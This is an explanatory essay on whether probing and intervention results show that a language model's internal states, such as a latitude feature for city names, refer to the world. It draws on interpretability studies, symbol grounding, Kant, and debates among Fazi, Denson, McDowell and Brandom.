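# What evidence internal probes and interventions give that a model's representations refer to the world

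## Probes, interventions and the question of reference

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, often with further training on human ratings or on tasks. To make a prediction, it computes long lists of numbers from the text it is given. Researchers have found ways to read facts about cities, dates, colours and the squares of game boards from these numbers, and ways to change the numbers and observe what the model then does. They disagree about what such results establish. A model trained only on text may have internal states that are about cities, or only internal states whose arrangement happens to match that of cities.

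Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave place names to Meta's Llama-2 models, which take in and produce only text. A simple formula applied to the models' internal numbers gave the approximate latitude and longitude of places that had not been used to derive the formula. For Cairo, at 30 degrees north, a good formula of this kind returns a latitude near 30.

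This can be read in two ways. The state that the name produces may refer to Cairo's position, in which case it is about a place in Egypt and would be wrong if Cairo lay somewhere else. Or the state may only be well placed among the model's other states, closer to the one for Alexandria than to the one for Oslo, and only the researcher with the atlas links it to Egypt. The formula would work on either reading, so its success doesn't show which is right. Researchers often favour the first, stronger reading in published work. *More than Correlation* (2023), which reports a similar formula for DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, presents its results as possible evidence that a language model "spontaneously learns the spatial world model". In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the philosopher Iwan Williams objects that researchers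 sometimes appear to treat a match between internal states and the world as enough for representation, or at least do not state what more they require.

### What a probe and an intervention are

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into new ones. The list of numbers a layer computes for a given input is an activation, here called *h*. In the Llama-2 models, *h* has thousands of entries, but an invented model with three is enough to show the arithmetic.

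| City | Activation *h* | Probe's prediction | True latitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | (5, 0, 1) | 60 | 59.9° north |
| Cairo | (2, 1, 2) | 30 | 30.0° north |
| Nairobi | (1, 3, 0) | 0 | 1.3° south |

A probe is a small separate model that predicts a property from activations. A linear probe does so with the formula

prediction = *w*·*h* + *b*

where *w* is a list of weights as long as *h*, *b* is a single number, and the dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The predictions in the table come from *w* = (10, −5, 5) and *b* = 5. For Cairo the sum is (10 × 2) + (−5 × 1) + (5 × 2) + 5 = 30.

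Researchers fit *w* and *b* to cities whose latitudes they already know, choosing the values that minimize the total squared error, usually with a penalty on large weights. The toy probe's success is worthless as evidence because the probe has four adjustable numbers and only three cities to match. Some choice of *w* and *b* would have matched almost any three values, including the cities' telephone codes. Researchers therefore judge a probe on cases that weren't used to fit it. The probe's output is in degrees because *w* and *b* were fitted to latitudes from the atlas, and nothing in the three activations is itself in degrees.

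An activation with three entries is a point in three-dimensional space, and one with eight thousand entries is a point in eight-thousand-dimensional space. A feature is a direction or pattern in that space that researchers connect with a property. In the toy model, the latitude feature is the direction of *w*. Adding (1, 2, 0) to any activation doesn't change the prediction, because 10 × 1 and −5 × 2 cancel out, while moving the activation along *w* changes the prediction fastest. Calling this direction a feature means only that researchers have connected it with latitude, and the model may or may not use it.

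To find out, researchers intervene by changing an activation and observing the effect on the model's output. They stop the computation at one layer, replace *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is a direction and α sets how far to push, and run the remaining layers on the result. Let *v* be (2, −1, 1), which points the same way as *w*, and let α be 1. Cairo's activation changes from (2, 1, 2) to (4, 0, 3), and the probe's prediction rises from 30 to 60. The altered activation has Oslo's position along the latitude direction but keeps Cairo's position along every direction at right angles to it, so it still differs from Oslo's activation.

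The rise from 30 to 60 follows from the arithmetic whatever the model does next, so the evidence has to come from the text the model produces. If the altered model, asked about midsummer in Cairo, gives an answer with nearly nineteen hours of daylight, the later layers seem to depend on that direction when they compute an answer for which latitude matters. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the direction, even though latitude could be read from it. Other interventions hold one entry at a chosen value or set it to zero (ablation).

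### From carrying information to referring

Four claims about the Cairo state are easy to confuse: that it carries information about latitude, that the model uses it, that it has content, and that it refers. Each claim is stronger than the one before.

A state carries information about latitude if it varies with latitude reliably enough that one can be recovered from the other. Millière and Buckner (2026), in their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this the information condition, which is usually tested with a probe. The condition is easy to meet. Activations that carry information about latitude also carry some about anything that correlates with latitude, such as winter temperature or how often the word "snow" appears near a city's name. Structural correspondence, a mapping under which relations among internal states mirror relations among other things, is also easy to find.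 Williams points out that such mappings are everywhere, so a theory that required only structural correspondence would count any structure as a representation of almost anything.

Saying that a model uses information is a stronger claim than saying that its internal states contain it, because some of that information may never be used. A model uses a state when its later computation depends on that state, and only an intervention can show this dependence. Even a successful intervention does not establish what the state is about.

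A representation, in the sense that matters here, is an internal state that is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate. Its content is what it represents as being the case. Suppose a model processes a story set in Paris, Texas, at about 34 degrees north. The name "Paris" produces a state from which a probe reads 49, the latitude of the French capital, and the model goes on to describe the long summer evenings of northern France. The state passes both earlier tests, since it usually varies with latitude and the output depended on it. Whether the state is wrong depends on its function. If its function was to give the latitude of the town in the story, this is misrepresentation, which means that the state's content is false of the case at hand. If its function was to track the words that usually appear near "Paris", it worked correctly. The probe and intervention results are the same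 in both cases. Millière and Buckner conclude more generally that these two tests cannot distinguish a representation from a mere link in a causal chain, and that a standard of correctness has to come from a theory of what the state is for. The theories they survey usually base that standard on a history of selection, which for a language model means its training.

Reference is the relation between a representation and the particular thing or property it is about. A state could have content without referring to anything. For example, a map of an invented island has content because it puts the harbour south of the mountain, which a copy could get wrong, but the island does not exist. Similarly, a model whose training text includes novels might hold equally orderly coordinates for cities that never existed. Such states would have internal coherence, meaning that they fit with one another whatever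 they are about. Anyone who claims that the Cairo state refers to Cairo must therefore explain what connects the state to that city. They must also show that their claim explains the evidence better than the text-statistics explanation, on which the state tracks patterns in text and matches the world only because the text does.

### Output words, understanding and consciousness

Probes and interventions give evidence about whether states inside a model refer to the world. Whether the model's words refer is a separate question, and the two can have different answers. The word "Cairo" in a printed atlas refers to Cairo, though nothing inside the printing press does. Millière and Buckner treat the two questions in separate sections, and report the argument of several philosophers that a model's words may inherit their reference from the human writers of its training text. If so, "Cairo" in a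 model's output would refer to the city even if every probe for latitude had failed. An internal state could also refer to Cairo in a model that never printed the name. The argument about inherited reference therefore doesn't strengthen the evidence about internal states.

Whether a model understands anything is a separate question from whether its representations refer to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that some language models can have states grounded in the world, but they expressly leave aside whether those models understand anything or have any mental properties. They allow that grounded states may be a step towards such capacities, but think they are probably not enough. Reference does not establish consciousness either, since a road map refers to roads and nobody thinks it is aware of them.

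### The symbol grounding problem and the octopus

Doubt about whether a machine's representations refer to the world predates today's models. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave it its standard form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), when most artificial intelligence worked by applying rules to symbols. These symbols are tokens that a program combines purely by their shape and that a person can systematically interpret. Harnad asked how their meaning could belong to the system itself, when it seems to come from the people who interpret them, as the meaning of a printed book does.

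Harnad's example is a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage to learn Chinese from it, much as cryptologists recover ancient languages, because they can draw on their first language and their experience of the world. For someone with no language at all, the task looks hopeless, because each string of characters leads only to more strings, in what Harnad calls a merry-go-round. He adds in a note that all of Chinese literature would be no more help than the dictionary, which makes his example similar to the training of a present-day text-only model. He proposed connecting some elementary symbols to the senses. A person who can pick out horses and stripes by sight could then recognise a zebra from the description "horse with stripes", and the word "zebra" would be grounded through the words "horse" and "stripes".

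Harnad thought neural networks were exempt from the symbol grounding problem and gave them the job of connecting names to things. But the networks he had in mind received sensory projections of objects, which a text-only model does not. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore restate the problem for vectors. A system that only turns vectors into other vectors seems as cut off from the world as one that only turns symbols into other symbols. They also doubt Harnad's solution, because linking the word "horse" to a stored image links one internal state to another without explaining what makes the image an image of horses.

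Most of the recent debate starts from a thought experiment about an octopus. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that speakers use them to convey, and holds that these intents concern something outside language. In the thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. An octopus that is very good at finding statistical patterns taps the cable, listens for a long time, then cuts it and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went, the octopus can only give the sort of reply B used to give. When A is running from a bear, holding a couple of sticks, and begs for help, it has nothing to offer. The octopus has never encountered a coconut or a rope,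 and it could not pick out the object a word refers to if shown several.

In their story, Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained on form alone would eventually be caught out. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models now often give plausible answers to requests like the one about the catapult, and they retell the story with an octopus that is never caught out. The story's conclusion survives this change, because fluent answers do not show what, if anything, the octopus's inner states are about. Williams makes a related adjustment, applying the story to representation. Bender and Koller were asking whether a system understands language, but their story raises the same difficulty for the claim that its internal states represent coconuts.

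Bender and Koller considered the suggestion that a network's internal representations are themselves a kind of meaning, and replied that these capture similarity between words, which is only a weak reflection of meaning, and lack an interpretation. Probing seemed to offer an answer because it examines what a model has built instead of inferring its limits from its training data. Kenneth Li tells a parable of such a discovery in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023), in which a crow that has only ever heard the moves of a board game turns out to have laid out the board in birdseed on the windowsill.

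### Questions to put to a published claim

A reader who meets the claim that a model's internal states refer to the world can ask, in this order:

1. Which world does the claim concern: physical places and things, a game, the world as people describe it, or the text itself?
2. Does the probe recover the property in cases that played no part in fitting it, and how much of its success is the probe's own work?
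3. When researchers change the state, does the model's output change in the way that the supposed content predicts?
4. Do the states fit with one another across related facts and different wordings?
5. Would patterns in the text alone produce the same results?
6. Can the state be wrong about the case at hand, and what would count as its being wrong?
7. Which facts outside the model tie the state to this thing and to no other?

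## Deciding which world the claim is about: Kant on appearances and things in themselves

The claim that a language model's internal states refer to the world is ambiguous unless "the world" is defined. Gurnee and Tegmark meant the places in an atlas. A sceptic who denies that the model's states refer to reality may mean those same places, in which case evidence about latitude bears on the dispute. If the sceptic instead means reality as it is apart from anyone's way of knowing it, no evidence about latitude could help. Immanuel Kant separated these two meanings in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, second edition 1787), which grew out of the question of how representations relate to their objects.

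### Kant's question to Herz

In February 1772, Kant wrote to his former student Markus Herz that he had long overlooked a problem on which all of metaphysics depended. He wanted to know what grounds the relation between a representation, which is in us, and its object, which usually is not.

Kant thought it was easy to explain how a representation relates to its object in two cases. In the first, the object acts on the senses and causes the representation. In the second, a mind brings the object into existence by thinking of it, as Kant supposed a divine mind would. Concepts such as cause and substance fit neither case. Kant held that people cannot get them from the senses, which show that one event followed another but not that it had to. Nor do people create causes by thinking of them. Yet people expect everything they experience to conform to these concepts.

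Mensch (2007), in *The Key to All Metaphysics*, traces the problem to two influences: David Hume's scepticism about necessary connections between events, and a letter from the mathematician Johann Heinrich Lambert. Lambert doubted that the intellect and the senses could be kept as far apart as Kant then wished, because a theory must in the end apply to phenomena again, as an astronomer's does. Kant refused to solve the problem by supposing that God had arranged for human concepts to match things. He called that idea the greatest absurdity one could hit upon, and held that even a perfect match would still need an explanation.

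A probe that recovers the latitude of Cairo also establishes a match, which raises the question of what explains it. Kant's own answer doesn't apply here. He eventually argued that concepts such as cause are conditions of having any experience of objects, so they must hold of whatever people experience. The latitude of Cairo is not such a condition. People had to discover it, and a model's latitude feature comes from training. The feature is closer to the easy case in which the object causes the representation, except that the causal chain runs from the city to surveyors and travellers, then to text, and then to the model. Kant did not consider whether such a chain could ground a representation's relation to its object.

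Commentators also disagree about which objects Kant was asking about. Lewis White Beck thought Kant still meant things as they are apart from experience, while Wolfgang Carl thought Kant already meant the objects of experience. *An Analysis on the Interpretation of the Herz Letter* presents Henry Allison's reading as something of a middle position. Mensch sides with Carl, because Kant had denied as early as 1770 that humans can grasp any particular thing by intellect alone.

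### Appearances, things in themselves and "outside us"

For Kant, an appearance is an object as people can experience it, and a thing in itself is an object considered apart from the conditions under which people can experience it. Those conditions include space and time. *Transcendental Idealism* (1988) quotes a definition in which Kant calls space and time "only sensible forms of our intuition" and denies that they belong to things in themselves.

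Cairo and the Nile are appearances in Kant's sense. He did not mean that they are illusions, although the word suggests it. Both are in space, both exist when nobody is looking at them, and a surveyor can be right or wrong about where they are.

Scholars probably agree less about how appearances relate to things in themselves than about any other major question in interpreting Kant, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Transcendental Idealism*. On a two-object reading, appearances and things in themselves are different items. Readers who take this view often treat appearances as something like ideas in the mind, as many of Kant's contemporaries did. On a two-aspect reading, they are the same things thought about in two ways. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant, Immanuel (1724–1804)* attributes such a reading to Gerold Prauss and to Allison, who find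 in Kant two kinds of concepts of objects, one that includes the conditions under which people can perceive the object and one that leaves them out.

Some readers combine parts of both views. They hold that appearances and things in themselves are the same things, and that the distinction is between the properties these things appear to have and the properties they really have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenalist Identity Readings and the Problem of Illusion* describes an apparent problem with this reading. If Cairo only appears to be in space, then everyone who gives it a latitude is mistaken, and Kant rejected that conclusion.

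Latitude is a position in space, so if Kant is right about space, things have latitudes only as objects of experience, not in themselves. On the two-object reading, a model's state could be about Cairo without being about whatever underlies the city. On the two-aspect reading, a state about Cairo is about something that can also be considered apart from space, but its latitude gives no information about Cairo considered in that way. On either reading, a researcher who checks a probe against latitudes from an atlas is making a claim about appearances, so the claim does not depend on which reading is correct.

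Kant noticed that the phrase "outside us" obscures this distinction. In the first edition of the *Critique* (page 373, cited as A373), he says that it sometimes means a thing in itself that exists distinct from us, and sometimes only something that belongs to outer appearance, meaning something in space. A chair is outside a person in the spatial sense. "Outside the model" has the same two senses. Cairo is spatially outside the model because it is in Egypt and the computer is somewhere else, and Gurnee and Tegmark needed only this sense. The objection that a model has no access to anything outside itself sounds stronger than it is when "outside" shifts from the spatial sense to the other without notice.

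### Three questions about a feature

Kant also asked what it takes for a thought to be about any object at all. He famously wrote that thoughts without content are empty and intuitions without concepts are blind (A51/B75, meaning page 51 of the first edition and page 75 of the second). For Kant, an intuition is a representation that makes a particular object present to someone, and humans have intuitions only through their senses. A concept is a general representation used to think about objects. A person can reason without contradiction about a thing that no possible experience could present, but Kant calls such thoughts empty because they give no knowledge of any object.

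Later philosophers call the property at issue here objective purport. A state has objective purport if the facts about an object determine whether the state is right. A state can have objective purport without referring to anything. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit, later named Vulcan. There is no such planet, so his hypothesis referred to nothing, but it had objective purport because astronomers could look for the planet, and their failure to find it counted against the hypothesis. A damp stain on a wall that happens to be shaped like Egypt has no objective purport, because nothing about Egypt could make the stain mistaken.

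Three questions about a feature follow from these distinctions:

1. Does it refer to objects of experience, such as cities?
2. Does it refer to things in themselves?
3. Does it have objective purport, so that it answers to an object at all?

The other two depend on objective purport, since a state that is not answerable to anything does not refer to a city. But researchers can make progress on only two of the three, because no probe could settle whether a feature refers to things in themselves. Fitting a probe requires true values, which surveyors and satellites can supply for latitude but nobody could supply for a thing in itself. Kant adds that even perfectly distinct perception would bring people no closer to things in themselves (A43/B60).

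The same limit applies to people. A neuroscientist who decodes a person's position in a room from brain recordings has to check the result against a camera or a tape measure, which are also objects of experience. No recording would show whether the person's brain states refer to the room as it is in itself, so a probe's inability to show this for a language model doesn't count against the model.

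Kant's sentence about empty thoughts looks more damaging for a text-only model, which has no senses and so no intuitions as he uses the word. But he thought people could know about an object they cannot perceive if laws connect it to something they do perceive. His example, in the same book (A226/B273), is a magnetic matter that people know about because they see the iron filings it attracts.

A person who has never been to Egypt can likewise know the latitude of Cairo from a book. The perceptions behind that figure were the surveyor's, although the reader has at least perceived other places and the page itself. With a text-only model, all of the perceptions were other people's. Kant doesn't say whether other people's perceptions can keep a thought from being empty, and recent writers who apply him to language models disagree on much the same point.

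### Whether cities are to the model what things in themselves are to us

A text-only model has access to text but not to cities, much as people, in Kant's account, have access to appearances but not to things in themselves. If the analogy holds, cities, which are appearances to us, would be things in themselves to the model. Evidence could then no more support the claim that a model's state refers to Cairo than it could support a claim about Cairo in itself.

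The analogy fails because researchers can compare a model's representation of a city with the city itself, whereas nobody can compare an appearance with a thing in itself. Researchers can check a probe's estimate of Cairo's latitude against the measured value, do the same for other cities, and count the errors. The text, the computer and the city are also in the same space and time, and a historian could in principle trace how facts about the city got into the text. Engineers can give a model another source of information about cities by training it on photographs, but on Kant's account an extra sense organ would not give people knowledge of things in themselves.

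A defender of the analogy could reply that the researchers make this comparison, not the model, and that text is all there is for the model. That is true of a text-only model, but it concerns what the model could check, and reference doesn't generally require the ability to check. People referred to water for thousands of years before anyone could test what it was made of.

A better objection is that the comparison is less independent than it looks. A probe outputs degrees because researchers fitted it to do so, and people invented the concept of latitude for their own purposes. Seo (2024), in *Unexplainability of Artificial Intelligence Judgments and Functional Implementation in Kant's Perspective*, gives a simple case. An image classifier outputs the number 1, and people read this as "a dog is present in the image" or "there is a high probability that the image contains a dog". The number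 alone doesn't determine which reading is correct. Seo is discussing the logical form of machine judgments, not reference, but a probe's output depends on people's interpretation in the same way.

Researchers often bring in their own concepts through their definitions. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) defines a concept as a hidden variable whose values each correspond to an attribute that people can interpret, such as tense, sentiment or topic. A method built on this definition can only find features that match something people already have a word for.

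Tools that search for features without labels reduce this dependence but don't remove it. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns its own features and rebuilds activations from a small number of them. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on models from the Pythia family. They graded them by how closely their features correlated with the outputs of probes for 27 contrasts that people had labelled, such as singular and plural or country and capital. All four scored below 0.8 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper treats the score as a measure of how well an autoencoder recovers the concepts in a model. A low score could also mean that the model's features divide things up differently from human concepts, and a test based on human labels can't distinguish this from a failure to recover the model's concepts.

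Because of this objection, a successful latitude probe is only weak evidence that the model sorts places by latitude, rather than by some mixture of climate, language and distance that people have no name for. But the analogy with things in themselves still fails. Although people chose to measure position in degrees from the equator, they did not choose where Cairo and Oslo fall on that scale, at 30 and 60. A probe can get these values wrong, which would be impossible if it only reflected the researchers' own concepts.

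### Fazi's separate world and Denson's shared one

The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi applies Kant directly to language models and reaches a conclusion close to the analogy. In *The Computational Search for Unity* (2024), she argues that language models lack the connection between words and things that gives human language its reference, but build an internal reality out of the relations among their own representations, and so have, in her phrase, *a* world and not *the* world. She defends this view against a critic in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* (2025).

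Fazi's argument starts from synthesis, Kant's name for the activity by which a mind combines many representations into one whole. Kant thought that experience of objects requires such a whole. Fazi thinks that a language model also performs a synthesis, though it unifies a structure rather than a self, and she doesn't claim that the model is conscious. On her account, an output is true for the model insofar as it coheres with the model's own encodings. Readers see an invented citation as an error because they compare the text with their own world.

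The media theorist Shane Denson (2025), in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, agrees with Fazi that models produce real language by a kind of synthesis, but rejects the idea of a separate world. He relies on a 1974 paper in which the philosopher Donald Davidson attacked the idea that different languages or cultures might organise reality in ways that nobody could translate into one another. Davidson argued that to recognise something as language at all, an interpreter must be able to make sense of much of it, which requires assuming broad agreement about what exists. The interpreter can identify individual mistakes only against this agreement. Denson applies the argument to invented citations. A reader who calls one an error has already taken the model's text to be about the reader's own world.

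Denson then has to explain how the text of a machine with no senses and no beliefs could be about that world. He argues that it inherits the connection from the people who wrote the training data. Training breaks everything down into vectors, so no single belief of theirs survives as a belief behind any particular sentence. But their beliefs shape the output as a whole, so models refer to the shared world indirectly and in the aggregate, with people acting as their senses. Denson doesn't equate models with people, and suggests that Martin Heidegger's description of animals as "poor in world" might suit machines better.

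Fazi replies that the interpreter supplies the broad agreement. It is the reader who finds an answer plausible and who discovers that it is false. She compares models to visitors from another planet, who would still approach people from their own world even while the two sides built a common one. She therefore counts three worlds: the machine's, the human one and a shared one. She also denies that separate worlds would make comparison impossible. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, the philosophers of science whom Davidson criticised, never thought that failures of translation ruled out all comparison, and she thinks he misdescribed them.

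Denson's position on output text is the stronger one, but his argument doesn't cover the internal states that a probe reads. He says that there is no translation between a model's vectors and the language that people read. Reference in the aggregate is also a much weaker claim than that one particular feature refers to one particular city. His use of Davidson has a gap, because Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences that a speaker holds true, and Denson accepts that a model holds nothing true. He has to fill that gap with the beliefs of the people who wrote the training data, which makes his view a version of the argument that a model's words inherit their reference.

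Fazi's view also covers a model's internal states, and the probing results pose a problem for it. If a model's internal relations formed a self-contained world, it would be surprising that its states for place names match positions on the Earth. Fazi can correctly answer that people chose to look for latitude, that people made the comparison, and that a match is not reference. But these points don't explain the match. Any explanation is likely to trace it through the training text to the cities themselves, which would make the model's world much less self-contained than she describes.

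Part of the disagreement comes from the word "representation". Kant used it for almost anything in the mind, including sensations, and Fazi also uses it for states that need not refer to anything outside the model. Anyone who reserves the word for states that can be accurate or inaccurate will ask what could make the states in the internal world Fazi describes inaccurate. Coherence with the model's own encodings is a weak standard, because an invented citation may meet it as well as a real one. This internal world also differs from Kant's realm of appearances, which consists of the ordinary public objects that surveyors measure, so a Kantian has no special reason to place Cairo beyond the model's reach.

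### Whether models copy the human picture of the world

Liu and colleagues take a position between these two. In an appendix, they argue that language models mimic the human world model, the simplified picture people use to reason and act, rather than the world itself. On the estimate they cite, people take in about a billion bits per second through their senses but express only about ten in their behaviour, so their picture of the world must leave out nearly everything. Models learn from text, which records that picture.

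The main part of their paper is a theorem, which seems at first to support this claim. They assume that hidden concepts generate text, and that these concepts are ones people can interpret. Under further conditions, chiefly that the text nearly determines which concepts lie behind it, they prove that a model trained to predict the next piece of text will have activations of roughly this form:

*f*(*x*) ≈ **A** · log *p*(*c* | *x*) + **b**

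Here *x* is the text so far, *f*(*x*) is the activation in the final layer, and *p*(*c* | *x*) lists the probability of each combination of concepts given the text. The matrix **A** and the list **b** are the same for every text. If the text makes the next word more likely to be French, the activation moves in a fixed direction associated with French, and a linear probe can detect this.

They tested a consequence of the theorem on word pairs that differ in one respect, such as "accept" and "accepts", "Austria" and "Vienna", or "April" and "avril". For each kind of pair, they calculated the average direction from one word to the other, and separately fitted a probe to tell the two words apart. In models from the Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek-R1 families, each probe lined up mainly with the direction for its own kind of pair. The result held when they calculated the directions from one half of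 the pairs and fitted the probes on the other half.

This supports the theorem's account of why linear probes work. It doesn't show that models copy the human picture instead of the world, because the theorem assumes human concepts and has no separate term for the things those concepts are about. In the theorem, a model that tracked Vienna's actual position would be indistinguishable from one that tracked where writers believe Vienna is. The claim about the world rests on a discussion in the appendix, not an experiment.

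*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) offers more direct support for half of the claim. It reports that models asked to infer concepts from descriptions organise them much as people do, and concludes that this structure can arise from predicting language "even without real-world grounding". The similarity doesn't imply that the models' concepts are not about the world, since human concepts have much the same structure and people use them to think about real dogs and cities.

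*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives a reason to expect language models to do more than imitate human thought. A system predicting how the sequence 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 continues does better to encode "prime numbers" than to memorise the list. Similarly, the most efficient way to predict many descriptions of physical events may be to encode whatever produced them. That includes the writers' beliefs and intentions, and may also include aspects of causality and simple physics. The argument is about what training could favour, and the best evidence for it comes from small models trained on board games.

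Liu and colleagues are probably right about where a model's information comes from, but a representation can be about something other than its source. A cartographer who draws a map of Egypt entirely from older maps has still drawn a map of Egypt, though a simplified one. If the older maps put Aswan in the wrong place, the new map will too, and it will be wrong about Aswan.

The best reply for Liu and colleagues is that cases where the world and the human picture of it differ could show which one a model represents. Many people think Rome is south of New York, although it is about a degree further north. If a model's states regularly matched such mistakes even when its training text also contained the correct coordinates, the claim that it copies the human picture would have some evidence of its own. Where belief and geography agree, as they do for most cities, probing can't distinguish the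 two accounts.

### Coherence without friction

The philosopher John McDowell raised a more basic problem for any view that rests on internal fit. His *Mind and World* (1994) is about human thought, and it criticizes the coherentism he found in Davidson, the view that only other beliefs can justify a belief. On that view, the world can cause a person to believe something but can't give them a reason to believe it. McDowell objected that thinking would then be a "frictionless spinning in a void". Beliefs might support each other perfectly, but nothing would make them answerable to how things are, so it would be unclear why they should count as beliefs about anything.

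In McDowell's view, adding a causal influence from outside doesn't help, because being caused to believe something is not a reason to believe it. A blow to the head can change what a person believes without showing that the new belief is true. His solution, developed from Kant's sentence about thoughts and intuitions, is that perception already involves concepts. A person can see *that* the cup is on the table, and what the person sees is a reason for believing it.

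Applied to language models, this counts against treating coherence among internal states as evidence of reference. Hilary Putnam's permutation argument supports a similar conclusion by showing that one can reassign what every word refers to without changing which sentences are true. McDowell's objection also applies to both sides of the exchange about separate worlds. Fazi gives internal coherence priority over correspondence, so her model's states have nothing external to answer to. She can accept this, since she never claimed that they answer to the human world, but she then has to give up the claim that they have objective purport with respect to it. Denson's appeal to a shared world relies on Davidson, whose account of belief is the target of McDowell's objection.

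Davidson replied that the causes of a person's beliefs help to determine what the beliefs are about, so a coherent set of beliefs could not be disconnected from the world as a whole. A defender of language models can similarly argue that cities causally constrain a model's states, because training constantly corrects the model's predictions against text that depends on cities. McDowell would answer that this correction only causes the model's states and gives no reason for them, and that in a text-only model the immediate cause is the next word, whether or not what the text says is true.

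McDowell belongs to the Pittsburgh school, a group of philosophers who took from Kant the idea that concepts are rules and that using one makes a person liable to correction. Wilfrid Sellars wrote in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that saying someone knows something places them in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), describes a parrot trained to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as any person, but iron also responds reliably to damp by rusting, and nobody thinks that rust represents damp. The parrot lacks the concept because it has no idea that being red rules out being green, or that it would have to withdraw the word if the light turned out to be coloured.

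None of these books discusses language models, but a latitude feature that only varies reliably with latitude is in the same position as the rust. By Brandom's test, someone has a concept if they can draw the right consequences and keep track of what they have committed themselves to. A single probe doesn't measure either ability. Current models draw consequences in text, often correctly, and will withdraw a statement when given a reason. A follower of Brandom would ask whether the model is bound by the statement or only produces the words of someone who is.

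Philosophers who prefer a biological approach find this standard too demanding. A honeybee's dance directs other bees to food and can send them to the wrong place, even though bees do not justify their dances to each other. If a history of selection can set the standard for a correct dance, training might set the standard for a model's states. A feature could then refer to Cairo even if the model had no concept of a city in Brandom's sense. Both camps require that the state can be wrong, but they disagree about where the standard comes from.

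## Reading facts about the world from a model's activations

Looking for a standard of correctness for a latitude feature makes sense only if the model's activations contain information about latitude. Probing studies provide the evidence that they do. A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model, so much of the work in a good study is ruling those reasons out.

### A probing study from start to finish

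Researchers first choose a property and get its true values from a source outside the model. Gurnee and Tegmark took place names and coordinates from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. They kept only places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years, since a model's training text may contain nothing about an obscure village. They also built datasets of historical figures, artworks and news headlines, with dates in place of coordinates.

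They then gave a model one name at a time and saved the activation at every layer for the last token of the name. A token is a piece of text that the model processes as a unit. The position matters because these models process text from left to right, so in "Caspian Sea", the activation at "Caspian" cannot depend on "Sea".

Gurnee and Tegmark trained only the probes. The models were the base versions of Llama-2, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the smaller Pythia models. The researchers compiled lists of names with coordinates or dates, and used those values only to fit and test the probes. Some secondary accounts get this wrong. Williams, for example, writes that they trained the models on a tailored dataset of text about dates and locations. That would make the result much less interesting, because they would have taught the models the facts they then looked for.

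When researchers split the names into a fitting set and a test set, they have to keep near-duplicates in the same set. Many of the New York entries are buildings that share a complex, such as a university, with other entries, so Gurnee and Tegmark kept each complex within one set. Otherwise a probe could have located a test building by memorising its neighbour's location.

They fitted each probe by choosing the weights *W* that minimize

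‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

where *A* has one row of activations for each name, *Y* holds the true values, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. To score the probe on the test names, they used

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

Perfect predictions score 1, guessing the average for every place scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative. These are the scores for linear probes at 60% of the way through the layers:

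| Dataset | Names | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| New York Times headlines, publication date | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

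Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. It was higher in larger models. Adding a question about latitude and longitude before the name made little difference, but adding ten random tokens lowered accuracy.

Even a score of 0.91 leaves a typical error of about 30% of the spread in the true values, because the square root of 1 − 0.91 is 0.3. Barenholtz (2026) repeated part of the study in *World Properties without World Models* and obtained almost the same scores for Llama-2-7B. For the places in one comparison, half of the predictions were off by more than about 760 kilometres, which is farther than Aswan is from Cairo.

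### Whether the map is in the model or in the probe

The last step in a probing study is to compare the score with baselines, and Gurnee and Tegmark explain why the map of the world needs one. Suppose a model has no feature for latitude, only one feature for each country. A probe could give the Egypt feature a weight of 27 and the Norway feature a weight of 62, roughly the latitudes of the countries' centres. It would then place every city at the centre of its country, but the map would be in the probe's weights, since the model would represent only the countries.

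A probe that identified only a place's country would score very well. Barenholtz tested a predictor that is given each place's true country and returns the average coordinates of that country's places in the fitting set. It scored 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the Llama-2 probes. Within countries, the probe on Llama-2-7B did much worse than its overall score suggests, with predictions that correlated with the true values at only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude.

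Holding out whole countries can help distinguish a probe that reads location directly from one that combines features for individual countries. If the probe is fitted without any places in Egypt, it can't learn the right weight for an Egypt feature. Gurnee and Tegmark held out each country in turn. For each place tested, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Chance would give 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, this share rose from 0.07 with ordinary splits to 0.16 when the place's country was held out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance.

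They called this weak evidence that the model had learned the layout itself, because features for larger regions could have the same effect. For example, a North Africa feature whose weight was fitted to Libya and Algeria would put Egypt in about the right place.

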